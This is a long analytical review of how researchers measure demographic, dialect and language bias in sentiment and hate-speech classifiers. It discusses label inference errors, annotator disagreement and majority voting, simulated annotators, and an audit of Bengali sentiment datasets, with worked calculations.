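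Where profiles give no gender, researchers often guess it from first names. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, accepted a name only if it had at least four letters and at least 90% of people with that name in the 1990 US census were of one gender. The guesses were over 90% accurate, but the rule discarded about 70% of the reviews. Thelwall warns that the remaining sample may over-represent older people, if younger ones prefer pseudonyms such as "flyboy33", and that it leaves out many Sikhs, whose first names are often gender-neutral.

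Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, estimated Twitter users' age, gender and race by running their profile pictures through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service. They took each user's country from the location in the profile.

They avoided inferring these attributes from the tweets. A program that identifies Black authors by their slang will select tweets full of that slang, so a system that handles the slang badly will look biased against Black authors in general, including those who never use it. The choice of method can reverse a finding. In the English tweets they studied, the n-word was more typical of white authors, whereas an earlier study that inferred race from the text had linked it to Black authors.

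### How wrong group labels distort a gap

Mistakes about who wrote a text usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system misreads 20% of texts by men and 10% of texts by women, and the sample contains equal numbers of each. If an auditor puts a tenth of each gender in the wrong group, the "men" are 90% men and 10% women, with an error rate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%. The "women" have an error rate of 11%. The measured gap is 8 points instead of 10. In general,

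measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

where e is the share of each group that the auditor mislabels. The formula assumes that the groups are the same size, that mistakes are equally common in both, and that they have nothing to do with how people write.

Misclassification distorts results for small groups much more. If 20 of 1,000 users are non-white and the software misclassifies 4% of each group, it will correctly label about 19 non-white users but also label 39 white users as non-white. Two-thirds of the "non-white" group would then be white, and the measured gap would be about a third of its true size. This is a realistic worry for Huang and colleagues' Italian data, where the software classified only 1.8% of users as non-white. They left race out of their bias results for Italian and Polish because the groups were so uneven.

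If the mistakes depend on how people write, the gap can also grow or change direction. For example, an auditor using a name list that covers older women's names better than younger women's would compare mostly older women with men of all ages.

### The five-language Twitter corpus

Huang and colleagues' corpus is one of the few multilingual collections with information about authors, but it was built for detecting hate speech, not sentiment. It contains about 106,000 tweets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, more than three-quarters of them in English.

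To check the inferred attributes, three crowdworkers judged the age, race and gender of 50 users per language from their photographs. Face++ matched the majority judgement for 82.8% of users on age (in two bands), 88.4% on race (white or non-white) and 94.4% on gender. If the formula above applies, these error rates would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 6.6 for age, 7.7 for race and 8.9 for gender. The crowdworkers saw only the photographs, so the check measures whether the software agrees with strangers' impressions, not whether either matches how the users would describe themselves. The figures for single languages are rough because each is based on only 50 users. Agreement on race in Portuguese, for example, was 78%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

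The researchers compared two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tweets that a system marks as hate speech, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful tweets that it misses. For each attribute they calculated

equality difference = Σ |group's error rate − overall error rate|

With two groups, this equals the difference between their error rates, because the overall rate lies between the two. In English, the most accurate system classified about 90% of tweets correctly. Its false positive rates differed by 11.8 points between users above and below the median age, 6.3 points by race, 6.1 between Americans and others, and 5.5 by gender. The formula uses absolute values, so these figures don't show which group's harmless tweets the system flagged more often.

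BERT had the smallest gaps, with English false positive rates that differed by only 0.9 points for gender and 1.2 for age. But it barely separated hateful from harmless tweets, scoring 0.58 in English and between 0.47 and 0.52 in the other languages on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. As with BLOOM in Chinese, small gaps mean little when a system is close to guessing, so an auditor should always report accuracy alongside them.

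The largest gender gaps were in Polish, where one system's false negative rates for men and women differed by 41 points. All 10,919 Polish tweets came from 86 popular accounts, an average of 127 each. A few prolific users with unusual habits could produce a gap that large, so it is weak evidence about Polish men and women in general.

### Gender and age in reviews

The clearest evidence on sentiment itself comes from Thelwall's experiments with TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants in England, written by UK residents. Thelwall used each review's star rating as the correct answer. He kept at most one review per person, included equal numbers at every rating, and analysed restaurants, three-star hotels and four-star hotels separately. These precautions matter because men and women may review different places or give different ratings, either of which could affect accuracy.

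Thelwall trained the system on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels, half by men and half by women, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.78 with women's ratings and 0.76 with men's. The system still did worse on men's reviews than on women's when it was trained only on men's reviews, so the gap didn't come from having too few reviews by men in the training data. With one exception, the same pattern appeared in every type of review and at every training size. Training only on one gender's reviews slightly improved predictions for that gender, but doubling the size of a mixed training set improved them more.

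Thelwall's *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018) found that a system based on a list of sentiment words performed worse on men's reviews than on women's. The classifiers in the 2026 study of self-labelled emotions also performed worse on men's writing.

A gap of 0.02 in correlation is small, but correlation misses an important kind of bias, a constant error in one group's scores. If a system scored every review by a man exactly one star too low, its correlation with men's ratings wouldn't change. An auditor should also report the average error for each group, keeping the plus or minus sign.

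Other researchers have tested whether information about the author makes a system more accurate. Hovy's *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (2015) used Trustpilot reviews in five languages and found consistent, significant improvements from adding age or gender in three classification tasks. This is good evidence that groups use language differently. Women, for example, are more likely than men to use the word "weakness" in a positive way. But the improvements don't measure bias, because adding the author's gender could raise accuracy equally for men and women and leave the gap between them unchanged.

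The improvement may also depend on older technology. *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (2022) points out that the earlier results relied on methods such as gender-specific word lists. The paper reports attempts to adapt pretrained models to demographic groups and describes the problem as still unsolved.

### Languages as groups

An auditor can also treat the speakers of a language as a group. This is easier in one respect, since the text itself shows which language it is in. Wong (2024), in *Analyzing Language Bias Between French and English in Conventional Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews, with equal numbers in each language and equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. These are the results for the more accurate type, a support vector machine:

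| Reviews | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in French | Parity ratio | Equalised odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 85.9% | 91.8% | 0.962 | 0.528 |
| DVDs | 85.4% | 86.4% | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| Books | 86.1% | 88.9% | 0.985 | 0.814 |

The parity ratio is the lower of the two languages' positive classification rates divided by the higher. For music it is close to 1, which suggests equal treatment, even though the classifier was wrong far more often in English. This can happen because half the reviews in each language were positive, and false positives offset false negatives in the positive classification rate. Suppose the classifier labels 86% of positive English reviews and 14% of negative ones as positive. Its positive classification rate is (86% + 14%) ÷ 2 = 50%. If the French figures are 92% and 8%, the rate is again 50%, so the parity ratio is exactly 1.

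The equalised odds ratio compares the two kinds of error separately. Wong's formula divides the lower true positive rate (the share of positive reviews that the classifier labels positive) by the higher, does the same with the false positive rates, and multiplies the results. In the invented example this gives 86/92 × 8/14 = 0.53, almost the same as the published figure for music. The parity ratio drops only when errors are skewed towards one label more in one language than in the other. This happened with Wong's second classifier, naive Bayes, which had a parity ratio of 0.813 for music.

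The better result for French is surprising because developers have far more resources for English. Wong suggests that French reviewers may write more uniformly or use clearer sentiment words, but didn't test either idea. The gap was also 5.9 points for music but only 1.0 for DVDs, with the same languages and method. A general advantage for French would not explain that difference, so the subject of the reviews probably matters as much as the language.

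Khan, in *Mutually Intelligible, Separate Outcomes*, compares Hindi and Urdu, which are so similar in everyday speech that their speakers understand each other. Written Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, so Khan tested three models on text in Latin letters, with 6,999 examples per language divided equally between positive, neutral and negative:

| Model | Language of fine-tuning | Accuracy in Hindi | Accuracy in Urdu |
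|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Roman Urdu | Urdu | 37.6% | 57.1% |
| MuRIL | Hindi | 66.6% | 39.0% |
| mBERT | Both equally | 62.1% | 52.7% |

The first two gaps, 19.5 and 27.6 points, are unsurprising because Khan fine-tuned each of those models in only one of the languages, but some of the mistakes are still informative. MuRIL labelled 56% of the Urdu texts positive and only 8% neutral. It also made mistakes with *katil*, which literally means "killer" but can be high praise.

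mBERT's gap of 9.4 points is the fairest comparison, since it learned from equal amounts of both languages. But the Urdu texts were readers' comments from Pakistani newspapers, many of them about politics, and the Hindi texts were mostly reviews of films and products. Pakistani readers had typed the Urdu in Latin letters themselves, with all their own spellings, while software had converted the Hindi. Khan acknowledges that the effects of language, subject and spelling can't be separated with these data.

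### Matching the texts

Differences in label quality can also create a gap in measured accuracy between languages. Suppose a system correctly judges 90% of texts as positive or negative in each of two languages, but the test labels are wrong for 5% of texts in the first and 15% in the second. If the label errors are independent of the system's errors, the system's output will match 86% of the labels in the first language and 78% in the second. An auditor would report an 8-point gap even though the system is equally accurate in both.

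Khan recommends parallel test sets, which contain the same texts in both languages. Levy and colleagues, for example, used film subtitles to compare English with Hebrew. Parallel texts remove differences in subject, but a translator can weaken or strengthen a sentiment, and translated text often reads differently from what native speakers write. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of English and Swahili posts about stress has this weakness because it relied on machine translation.

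The alternative is to collect original texts about the same things, such as reviews of the same hotels in French and English, with equal numbers at each star rating. This keeps the natural wording, but people in one country may give three stars where people in another would give four. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a gap that appears with both is much more likely to be real. In either case, the auditor should have native speakers label the texts under the same instructions and should fine-tune the system on similar amounts of similar text in each language. Testing several subjects separately also helps, since Wong's results for music alone would have greatly overstated the gap for DVDs.

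### Dialect and stated identity

Texts are easier to match across dialects than across languages, because a writer can put the same request in two dialects with few changes. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) used this to separate a user's dialect from the identity the user states. They had the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In some versions of the prompt, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

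Haq and Saldías measured how often the models failed to complete the sentence, how similar the completions were to the original Wikipedia text, and how negatively the completions portrayed people compared with that text. The experiment didn't involve sentiment classification.

Qwen never refused, so the refusal results cover only Gemma. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. It almost never refused when the instruction was in dialect. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words but not to dialect.

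Their counts suggest a more complicated explanation, because Gemma evaded the task much more often whenever the user stated an identity, whichever one he gave. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, Gemma typically avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times with African American English, 95 times with the standard instruction and 16 times with Singaporean English. By subtraction, the white and Singaporean identity statements together account for another 848 evasions. The fairest test of stated identity compares "Black" with "white" in the same sentence, and that difference remains. African American English made little difference compared with the standard instruction, which is the fairest comparison for dialect.

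The portrayals of people became less favourable. Compared with the white versions, completions were slightly less negative when the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity and slightly more negative when the user wrote in the corresponding dialect. These differences were at most 0.016 on a negativity scale from 0 to 1. The dialect instructions were artificial ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and the sentence openings stayed in standard English, so real speakers might get different results.

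Dialect could matter more in sentiment analysis, where the system has to interpret the dialect text. Haq and Saldías cite research in which language models often distorted the sentiment of African American English. They also cite an estimate that this dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets. An auditor could ask speakers to write each review twice, once in dialect and once in standard English, and give both versions the same star rating. If the system made more errors on the dialect versions, the subject and author could not explain the difference, because both versions would share them.

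## Who labels the text, and what happens to their disagreements

When texts come without star ratings, annotators label them and often disagree. Dataset builders then need a rule for turning several labels into one.

### How a vote can remove a consistent reading

Most dataset builders resolve disagreements between annotators by majority vote, while others average numerical ratings or ask an expert to decide. The rule for breaking ties also affects the labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes African-language datasets for detecting hate speech, a related task, in which four annotators sometimes split two against two. In five languages, the builders labelled these tied texts "hate", so a text can count as hateful even if half its annotators thought otherwise.

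In an invented example, 80% of a language's speakers read a slang phrase as an insult, and the other 20%, all of them young, read it as friendly. Three speakers chosen at random label each tweet that contains the phrase. The friendly reading wins only if at least two of the three belong to the 20%, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A reading that a fifth of speakers share therefore becomes the label for only a tenth of the tweets. With five annotators per tweet, that figure falls to 5.8%, and with 15 it falls to 0.4%. Dataset builders usually hire more annotators to improve their labels, but under a majority vote this removes the minority's reading from the labels almost completely.

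A model trained on majority-vote labels will still do well in testing, even if the vote hid disagreement among annotators, because the test labels were chosen the same way. Averaging the ratings keeps some evidence of disagreement, but an average of "slightly negative" could mean either that annotators disagreed or that they all found the phrase slightly negative.

When annotators split two to one on a single tweet, nobody can tell from that tweet's labels whether they understood a slang phrase differently or one of them made a mistake. The difference shows only across many tweets. If the slang is the cause, the same annotator dissents every time the phrase appears. Nobody can check for that pattern once the dataset's builders have discarded the individual labels.

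### Why three annotators cannot represent a population

Belay and colleagues worked with the individual labels available for 12 of the 14 languages in AfriSenti, the collection of African tweets. These are the figures for seven of them:

| Language | Tweets | Annotators in total | Tweets with full agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 2,400 | 3 | 65.83% | 0.62 |
| Amharic | 2,000 | 3 | 63.55% | 0.54 |
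| Hausa | 23,631 | 3 | 61.46% | 0.61 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 4,571 | 9 | 52.48% | 0.53 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 17,242 | 11 | 50.78% | 0.46 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 8,719 | 6 | 45.83% | 0.34 |
| Kinyarwanda | 4,024 | 3 | 38.10% | 0.38 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters in Amharic, where 67% of the tweets are negative. Three people who picked labels at random in the dataset's proportions would all agree on about 31% of the Amharic tweets but only 13% of the Hausa ones. This is why Amharic has a lower kappa than Hausa even though full agreement is more common in Amharic.

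Eight of the 12 languages had three annotators each, and all three labelled every tweet. In Igbo, that was 29,563 tweets per annotator. Nigerian Pidgin had more annotators, but one labelled 46% of the tweets and another labelled 4%, so some annotators' habits influenced the dataset far more than others'.

A group that makes up 10% of a language's speakers will be missing from a random team of three annotators 73% of the time. A team needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including even one member of the group. One member isn't really enough, because nobody can tell which of that person's judgements the rest of the group would share.

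Real annotation teams are also not random samples of a language's speakers. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, used three undergraduates to label a sentiment dataset in Setswana, which has about eight million speakers. All three attended the same institution and studied African languages. They were well qualified to understand the tweets, but that does not mean their labels represent how farmers or pensioners would read them.

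A large, representative pool of annotators can reveal a group's general tendencies without showing how the group would read a particular text. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. The tasks included rating politeness and offensiveness, which are related to sentiment. Annotators' backgrounds played a significant role in the ratings. But each email in the politeness task received fewer than seven ratings on average, so a group with a tenth of the annotators contributed less than one rating per email.

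### How much demographics change sentiment labels

Ding and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on sentiment. They took 500 clips from MOSEI, a widely used collection of short YouTube videos in which people talk to the camera, and presented each clip as text, as sound, as silent video and as all three combined, which made 2,000 items. Each annotator rated 30 items from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive), judging the speaker's attitude rather than their own. Of the 1,034 Americans who took part, 886 passed the quality checks.

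The researchers recruited the first 500 annotators from a crowdwork platform without demographic limits. Women provided 79% of their labels, and people aged 30 or under provided 85%. The researchers then limited the task to people over 30, to people who weren't women and to people who weren't white, one restriction at a time. This lowered the shares to 73% for women and 67% for the younger annotators, but the US population is about 50% female and 40% under 30.

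Age and gender had statistically significant but small effects on ratings. Each additional year of age raised a rating by 0.0045 points (standard error 0.0013), so a 40-year difference would shift a rating by 0.18 points, or 3% of the scale. Gender shifted ratings by 0.066 points (standard error 0.032). Ethnicity had a significant effect only in combination with gender.

The difference of more than 4.5% in accuracy mentioned earlier came from a deliberately extreme comparison. Ding and colleagues had a program weight annotators by age and gender until their average ratings were as close as possible to MOSEI's original labels, and then as far away as possible. They also weighted the annotators to match the US census. These are the accuracies of three models measured against each set of labels:

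| Annotator mix | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the original labels | 77.8% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| US population | 77.0% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Furthest from the original labels | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |

The largest gap between the extremes is 4.9 points, for MulT. Switching from the most favourable mix to the US population changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, which better indicates how a more representative pool would have affected this dataset.

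Some of the apparent differences between groups also come from unequal numbers of ratings. Women's average ratings correlated at 0.76 with the original labels, compared with 0.60 for everyone else's. But each clip had roughly ten ratings from women and four from others, and an average of four ratings is noisier. That alone would reduce a correlation of 0.76 to about 0.70. Part of the gap remains, so gender probably matters here, but less than the two correlations suggest.

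Age bias can enter a dataset even without annotators. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences about older people from a blogging community, replaced "old" with "young", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. They report that the tools were 66% more likely to score the "young" versions positive. In their statistical model, this figure applies to tools that rely on word lists. For tools trained on labelled text, another term in the model almost exactly cancels the effect.

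Training data can still produce such a bias. Díaz and colleagues trained a classifier on more than a million tweets that were labelled automatically from their emoticons. On 169 new sentence pairs, the share of sentences classified as positive was 14 percentage points higher with "young" than with "old". After the researchers removed the 13,781 training tweets that contained either word, the difference was 1 point. The tweets' writers had in effect labelled them, so choosing better annotators could not have prevented the bias.

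### Whether a group predicts a person's labels

Díaz and colleagues' project also collected 59,240 labels from 1,481 people for 14,071 texts. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* uses these labels to measure how well the majority vote reflects each annotator. About a third of the annotators had very low agreement with the majority, even though their votes counted towards it.

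Average agreement with the majority label (kappa) was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did conservatives, moderates and liberals. The analysis left out every group with fewer than 50 annotators, including the one non-binary annotator. The test for race implies 2,390 observations, but there were only 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the evidence for a racial difference is weaker than it appears.

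Even if the difference is real, knowing an annotator's race would barely help predict how closely that person's labels match the final ones. Within each group, kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.26, five times the gap between the averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the majority more closely than a randomly chosen white annotator about 45% of the time.

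This measure could miss sharper disagreement on particular texts. Two groups might agree with the majority equally often but dissent on entirely different subjects. In the slang example, the young annotators would agree with everyone else on most tweets and differ only on those with the phrase. An auditor should therefore compare groups both on the whole dataset and on the texts the groups could be expected to read differently.

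*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) cites earlier research in which individual annotators often differed from one another more than demographic groups did. It also includes a breakdown of the annotators in Díaz and colleagues' data, all of whom were 50 or older. Although Díaz and colleagues were studying age, their data therefore can't show whether younger and older adults label sentiment differently.

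### Simulated annotators

Recruiting annotators from many groups is slow, so some researchers have used language models to simulate them. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested this on Díaz and colleagues' data. They gave five models a text and asked how a person with certain characteristics would rate it, then compared the answer with the label from the real annotator who had them. The data record nine attributes, including age, race, income and political views, and the researchers tried every combination.

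They measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats a near miss, such as "somewhat positive" for "very positive", as partly right:

| Model | No profile | All nine attributes | Best profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.388 | 0.305 | 0.366 (gender) |
| Llama | 0.347 | 0.281 | 0.350 (gender) |
| Qwen | 0.337 | 0.267 | 0.357 (education and Hispanic origin) |
| DeepSeek | 0.265 | 0.227 | 0.291 (five attributes) |
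| Mistral | 0.419 | 0.401 | 0.417 (living situation) |

For Gemma and Mistral, the last column gives the best single attribute, because no combination of attributes beat the version without a profile. Adding the annotator's full profile significantly reduced agreement with that annotator's label in every model except Mistral, where the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The few improvements are weak evidence that a well-chosen profile helps. Nine attributes allow 511 combinations, and testing each one at the usual 0.05 level would produce about 25 false positives per model even if no profile made a difference. A developer would need to check Qwen's best profile on new data before relying on it.

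The experiment could exaggerate the harm because it compared two different tasks. The model rated the text itself when given no profile, but predicted another person's rating when the prompt included one. A fairer baseline would have the model predict how "a person" would rate the text. The change of task can't be the whole explanation, however, because in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek the full profile did worse than any single attribute, and all those prompts set the same task.

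The models were also small (3 to 12 billion parameters), and all the texts were in English. Larger models might do better, but a model asked to answer as an older Black woman can draw only on what its training text associates with older Black women, which may well be the stereotype an audit is trying to detect. Simulated labels are a poor substitute for asking people until somebody shows otherwise for the language and group concerned.

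### Disagreement as information or error

When a dataset includes each annotator's labels, its users can make choices that its builders would otherwise make. A company whose customers are mostly young could give more weight to young annotators, and an auditor could measure a model's accuracy against each group's labels separately, as Ding and colleagues did. Developers can also train a model on the disagreement between annotators.

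Belay and colleagues clustered AfriSenti's annotators by how often each pair agreed. They then trained models to predict each cluster's label and took a vote of the predictions. Where a language had only three annotators, each one formed a separate cluster. The average F1 score over 12 languages was 0.43 for models trained on majority labels and 0.55 for the best version of the cluster-based method.

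The comparison is shaky evidence for keeping individual labels, despite the apparently strong result. The majority-vote models scored 0.235 in Nigerian Pidgin and 0.265 in Mozambican Portuguese, almost exactly what a model would get by giving every tweet the most common label. They seem to have learned nothing, which makes any alternative look good. One version of the new method appears to have failed in the same way in Amharic. The researchers also scored every method against the majority label, so a model would have received no credit for correctly predicting a minority's reading.

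A more basic objection is that some disagreement is just error. Annotators get tired, rush or misunderstand the instructions, and preserving their mistakes helps nobody. Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for such errors in the Setswana project, where the labelling software recorded the time of every label. After practising on 65 tweets, the three students labelled 3,500 others in seven batches. Their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

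The tweets themselves don't seem to have become harder. Their length made little difference to agreement, and neither did the likelihood that they were in a closely related language. The strongest predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet:

| Time between labels | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
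| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students who labelled a tweet at about the same time were in a similar frame of mind. In later batches, the students spread their work over more days, partly because of assignments and the end of term. Two of them also more often gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were labelling without much thought.

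This is good evidence that the labelling process affected the results, but the cause is less clear. The long gaps came mostly in the later batches, when the students may also have been bored, so the effects of time and fatigue are hard to separate. The runs are also ambiguous. Their average length grew from about 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, but even an attentive annotator would average about 1.6 on randomly ordered tweets with this dataset's mix of labels.

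The near-perfect agreement within a minute is also somewhat suspect. If the students' standards had drifted gradually, agreement should have kept falling between an hour and a day, but it stayed at 0.80. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but the students could still sit together and talk. If they did, the project's highest kappa reflects a shared opinion rather than three independent ones, and scheduling annotators to work simultaneously would raise agreement without improving the labels.

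Abdulmumin and colleagues put some of the disagreement down to ambiguous comments rather than error. In 1,448 pairwise comparisons, one student chose negative and another neutral, far more than the 420 splits between positive and neutral. They attribute this to indirect and ironic political comments, where it is hard to tell a report of bad news from a complaint about it. These negative-neutral splits also became more common in the later batches, so fatigue evidently contributed too.

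A dataset builder could separate careless or uncertain labels from real differences in reading by giving annotators some of the same texts again a few weeks later, without telling them. Annotators who change their label are unsure or careless, while those who repeat a label the others disagree with probably read the text differently. If several annotators from the same demographic group repeat the same minority label, they probably share a reading that a majority vote would remove.

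### What datasets record about their annotators

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* describes a middle option between releasing only a final label and releasing every individual label, which is to give the proportion of annotators who chose each label. This shows which texts annotators disagreed on, but not which annotators disagreed. The most detailed datasets, such as Díaz and colleagues', include the annotators' demographics along with their individual labels.

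Records of annotators' demographics seem to be rare. Ding and colleagues compared their data with three recent sentiment or emotion datasets, none of which included them. Belay and colleagues found that individual annotators' labels are scarce outside English, and the 40 datasets they used, which also cover emotion and hate speech, identify annotators only by number. Their method can show that two Nigerian Pidgin annotators label texts similarly, but not whether they share a region, a religion or only a habit of choosing "neutral".

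Publishing annotators' demographics is harder when there are few of them. Someone who knows the project could easily recognise one of three students from an age, gender and home town, and then look up how that person labelled thousands of political tweets. A builder could instead describe the team as a whole and say how it was recruited, which *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* recommends regardless of pool size. Labelling timestamps are less sensitive, and auditors can learn a lot from them, as the Setswana project shows.

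Builders of existing datasets can measure how much annotators vary without starting again. Ding and colleagues spent about $750 to collect around 15 ratings for each of 500 clips in one format, and they recommend relabelling a similar sample. The price would differ for Kinyarwanda or Twi, because the platform they used may have few speakers of either language. But a few hundred tweets labelled by 30 new annotators would reveal more about minority readings than another 10,000 labelled by the same three people.

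## What diverse collection changes and what it leaves

Many people who build software expect more diverse data to make it fairer. *The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism* (2023) describes a survey in which 44% of respondents named diversifying datasets as the main solution to racist algorithms. Just over 9% wanted more variety in techniques, such as the models themselves. The advice is hard to test in that form, because a dataset can be diverse in at least six ways, and each could correct a different fault:

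| What becomes more diverse | A fault this could correct | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | No labelled examples in a language | Prejudice in the added text |
| Sources | Missing vocabulary, such as political terms in a set of product reviews | Prejudice that all the sources share |
| Authors | Too few examples of a dialect or a style of complaint | Differences in how clearly groups express sentiment |
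| Annotators | Labels that reflect one group's reading | Minority readings that a majority vote removes |
| Developers | Search words and sources that a team didn't think of | Shortages of text that any team would face |
| Numbers per group (made equal) | Chance associations in a small sample | A different mix of labels within each group |

Extra data works best against associations that arise by chance. Suppose a training set mentions Bengali Buddhists in ten texts, each as likely to be positive as negative. The probability that at least seven will have the same label is 34%, so a model could easily learn that the word "Buddhist" predicts sentiment. With 1,000 such texts, a 70% majority would almost never happen. But if the texts are news articles that mention Buddhists mainly when someone has attacked a temple, a model trained on 1,000 of them will associate the word with negative sentiment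 even more strongly than a model trained on ten.

### The 2025 audit of 19 Bengali datasets

A developer who learns that a dataset is biased may look for another one. Das and colleagues tested how well that would work for Bengali in their 2025 audit. In January 2024 they searched Google Dataset Search for "Bengali sentiment" and "Bangla sentiment", discarded duplicates and datasets for other tasks, and kept 19. These averaged 16,415 labelled texts each, from sources such as social media, news sites and online shops. The researchers call them D1 to D19 to keep the developers anonymous.

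They fine-tuned two base models, the multilingual mBERT and the Bengali-specific BanglaBERT, on each dataset, which made 38 sentiment models. Every model then scored BIBED's sentence pairs. A model counted as biased only if its scores differed significantly in the same direction in at least eight of ten parts of the test data.

Both sentences in one pair state the plain fact "Water is an important element of the environment", but the Bangladeshi version uses *pani* for water and the Indian version uses *jol*. After fine-tuning on D1, mBERT scored the *pani* version 0.9758 (very positive) and the *jol* version 0.1062 (negative).

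The table gives the number of models that favoured each group, along with results from the 2024 audit of ready-made Bengali tools:

| Group favoured | mBERT (19 models) | BanglaBERT (19 models) | All 38 models | 2024 audit (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12 | 11 | 23 (61%) | 4 (31%) |
| Women | 5 | 4 | 9 (24%) | 5 (38%) |
| Neither gender | 2 | 4 | 6 (16%) | 4 (31%) |
| Muslims | 11 | 12 | 23 (61%) | 5 (38%) |
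| Hindus | 7 | 2 | 9 (24%) | 4 (31%) |
| Neither religion | 1 | 5 | 6 (16%) | 4 (31%) |
| Bangladeshis | 12 | 7 | 19 (50%) | 10 (77%) |
| Indians | 4 | 6 | 10 (26%) | 2 (15%) |
| Neither nationality | 3 | 6 | 9 (24%) | 1 (8%) |

All 38 models had a consistent bias on at least one of the three attributes, and only four had it on just one. One of those four, BanglaBERT fine-tuned on D13, had no consistent bias on gender or religion but favoured Indian identities in all ten parts of the test. A developer who had checked only gender and religion would have thought D13 an excellent choice.

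The standard for being free of bias is demanding. Each tenth of the data had about 2,500 explicit gender pairs, so a mean gap of less than 1% of the scale could count as bias. Some of the biases seem small. The D13 model's combined score difference for nationality was about 7, compared with 81 for BanglaBERT fine-tuned on D6, although opposite differences can cancel out in these totals. The finding that no dataset was free of bias is sound, but it doesn't mean that all 19 were equally biased.

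### When the same dataset favours opposite groups

Changing the base model often reversed a dataset's bias. On each attribute, four of the 19 datasets favoured one group with mBERT and the other with BanglaBERT. Eleven datasets reversed on at least one attribute. Das and colleagues conclude that bias comes from the combination of dataset and base model, although some reversals may only reflect random variation in training.

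The group a dataset favours with one base model is a poor guide to the group it will favour with another. In the published results, both base models showed a consistent bias on the same attribute after fine-tuning on the same dataset in 37 cases, and they favoured the same group in 25 of them. About 22 agreements would be expected even if the choice of dataset had no effect on which group was favoured, because most models favoured men, Muslims and Bangladeshis whatever the dataset.

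The general tendency could come from the pretraining text, from something the Bengali datasets share, or from the test itself. Both audits used BIBED, but the 2024 tools were split almost evenly between favouring men and favouring women, so the test sentences alone can't explain why the 2025 models mostly favoured men. The sentences could explain part of the preference for Bangladeshis, which appears in both audits. Some come from Bangladesh's national encyclopedia and its laws, so their Indian versions may be false or odd.

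The two audits don't show whether Bengali systems became more or less biased between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 tools came from the software repositories PyPI and GitHub, and many used simple classifiers or small neural networks instead of a BERT model. Das and colleagues also used a stricter significance threshold in the earlier audit, 0.0025 instead of 0.01. Even at that threshold, all 13 tools were biased on at least one attribute. The only tool without a consistent nationality bias favoured women and Hindus.

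The 2025 audit also includes three datasets that mix sources. D9 combines social media, blogs and news sites, D15 adds product reviews to a similar mixture, and D18 compiles existing datasets and text from the web. D9 favoured men, Muslims and Bangladeshis with both base models. D15 and D18 favoured men with mBERT and women with BanglaBERT. Three datasets are too few for a fair comparison with the rest, but a wide range of sources didn't prevent bias in these.

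Pretraining on more languages didn't help either. Each base model had 57 results, one for each combination of dataset and attribute. BanglaBERT showed no consistent bias in 15 of them, compared with six for mBERT. Das and colleagues therefore recommend models that specialise in the language concerned. This comparison supports the same conclusion as the experiments on cross-lingual transfer, but less strongly, because the two base models differ in more than the number of languages.

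### Whether developers' backgrounds matter

Das and colleagues found no significant link between the developers' demographics and the groups their datasets favoured. The p-values were 0.77 for gender, 0.27 for religion and 1.0 for nationality. However, only 12 of the 19 datasets had developers who answered the survey. Bangladeshi Muslim men developed nine of those 12, Bangladeshi Muslim women developed two, and a team of Muslim and agnostic Bangladeshi men developed the last.

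The nationality test had no comparison group because all the developers were Bangladeshi. The religion test compared one partly agnostic team with 11 Muslim developers or teams, and no Hindus took part. Neither test could show whether Indian or Hindu developers would have produced datasets with different biases.

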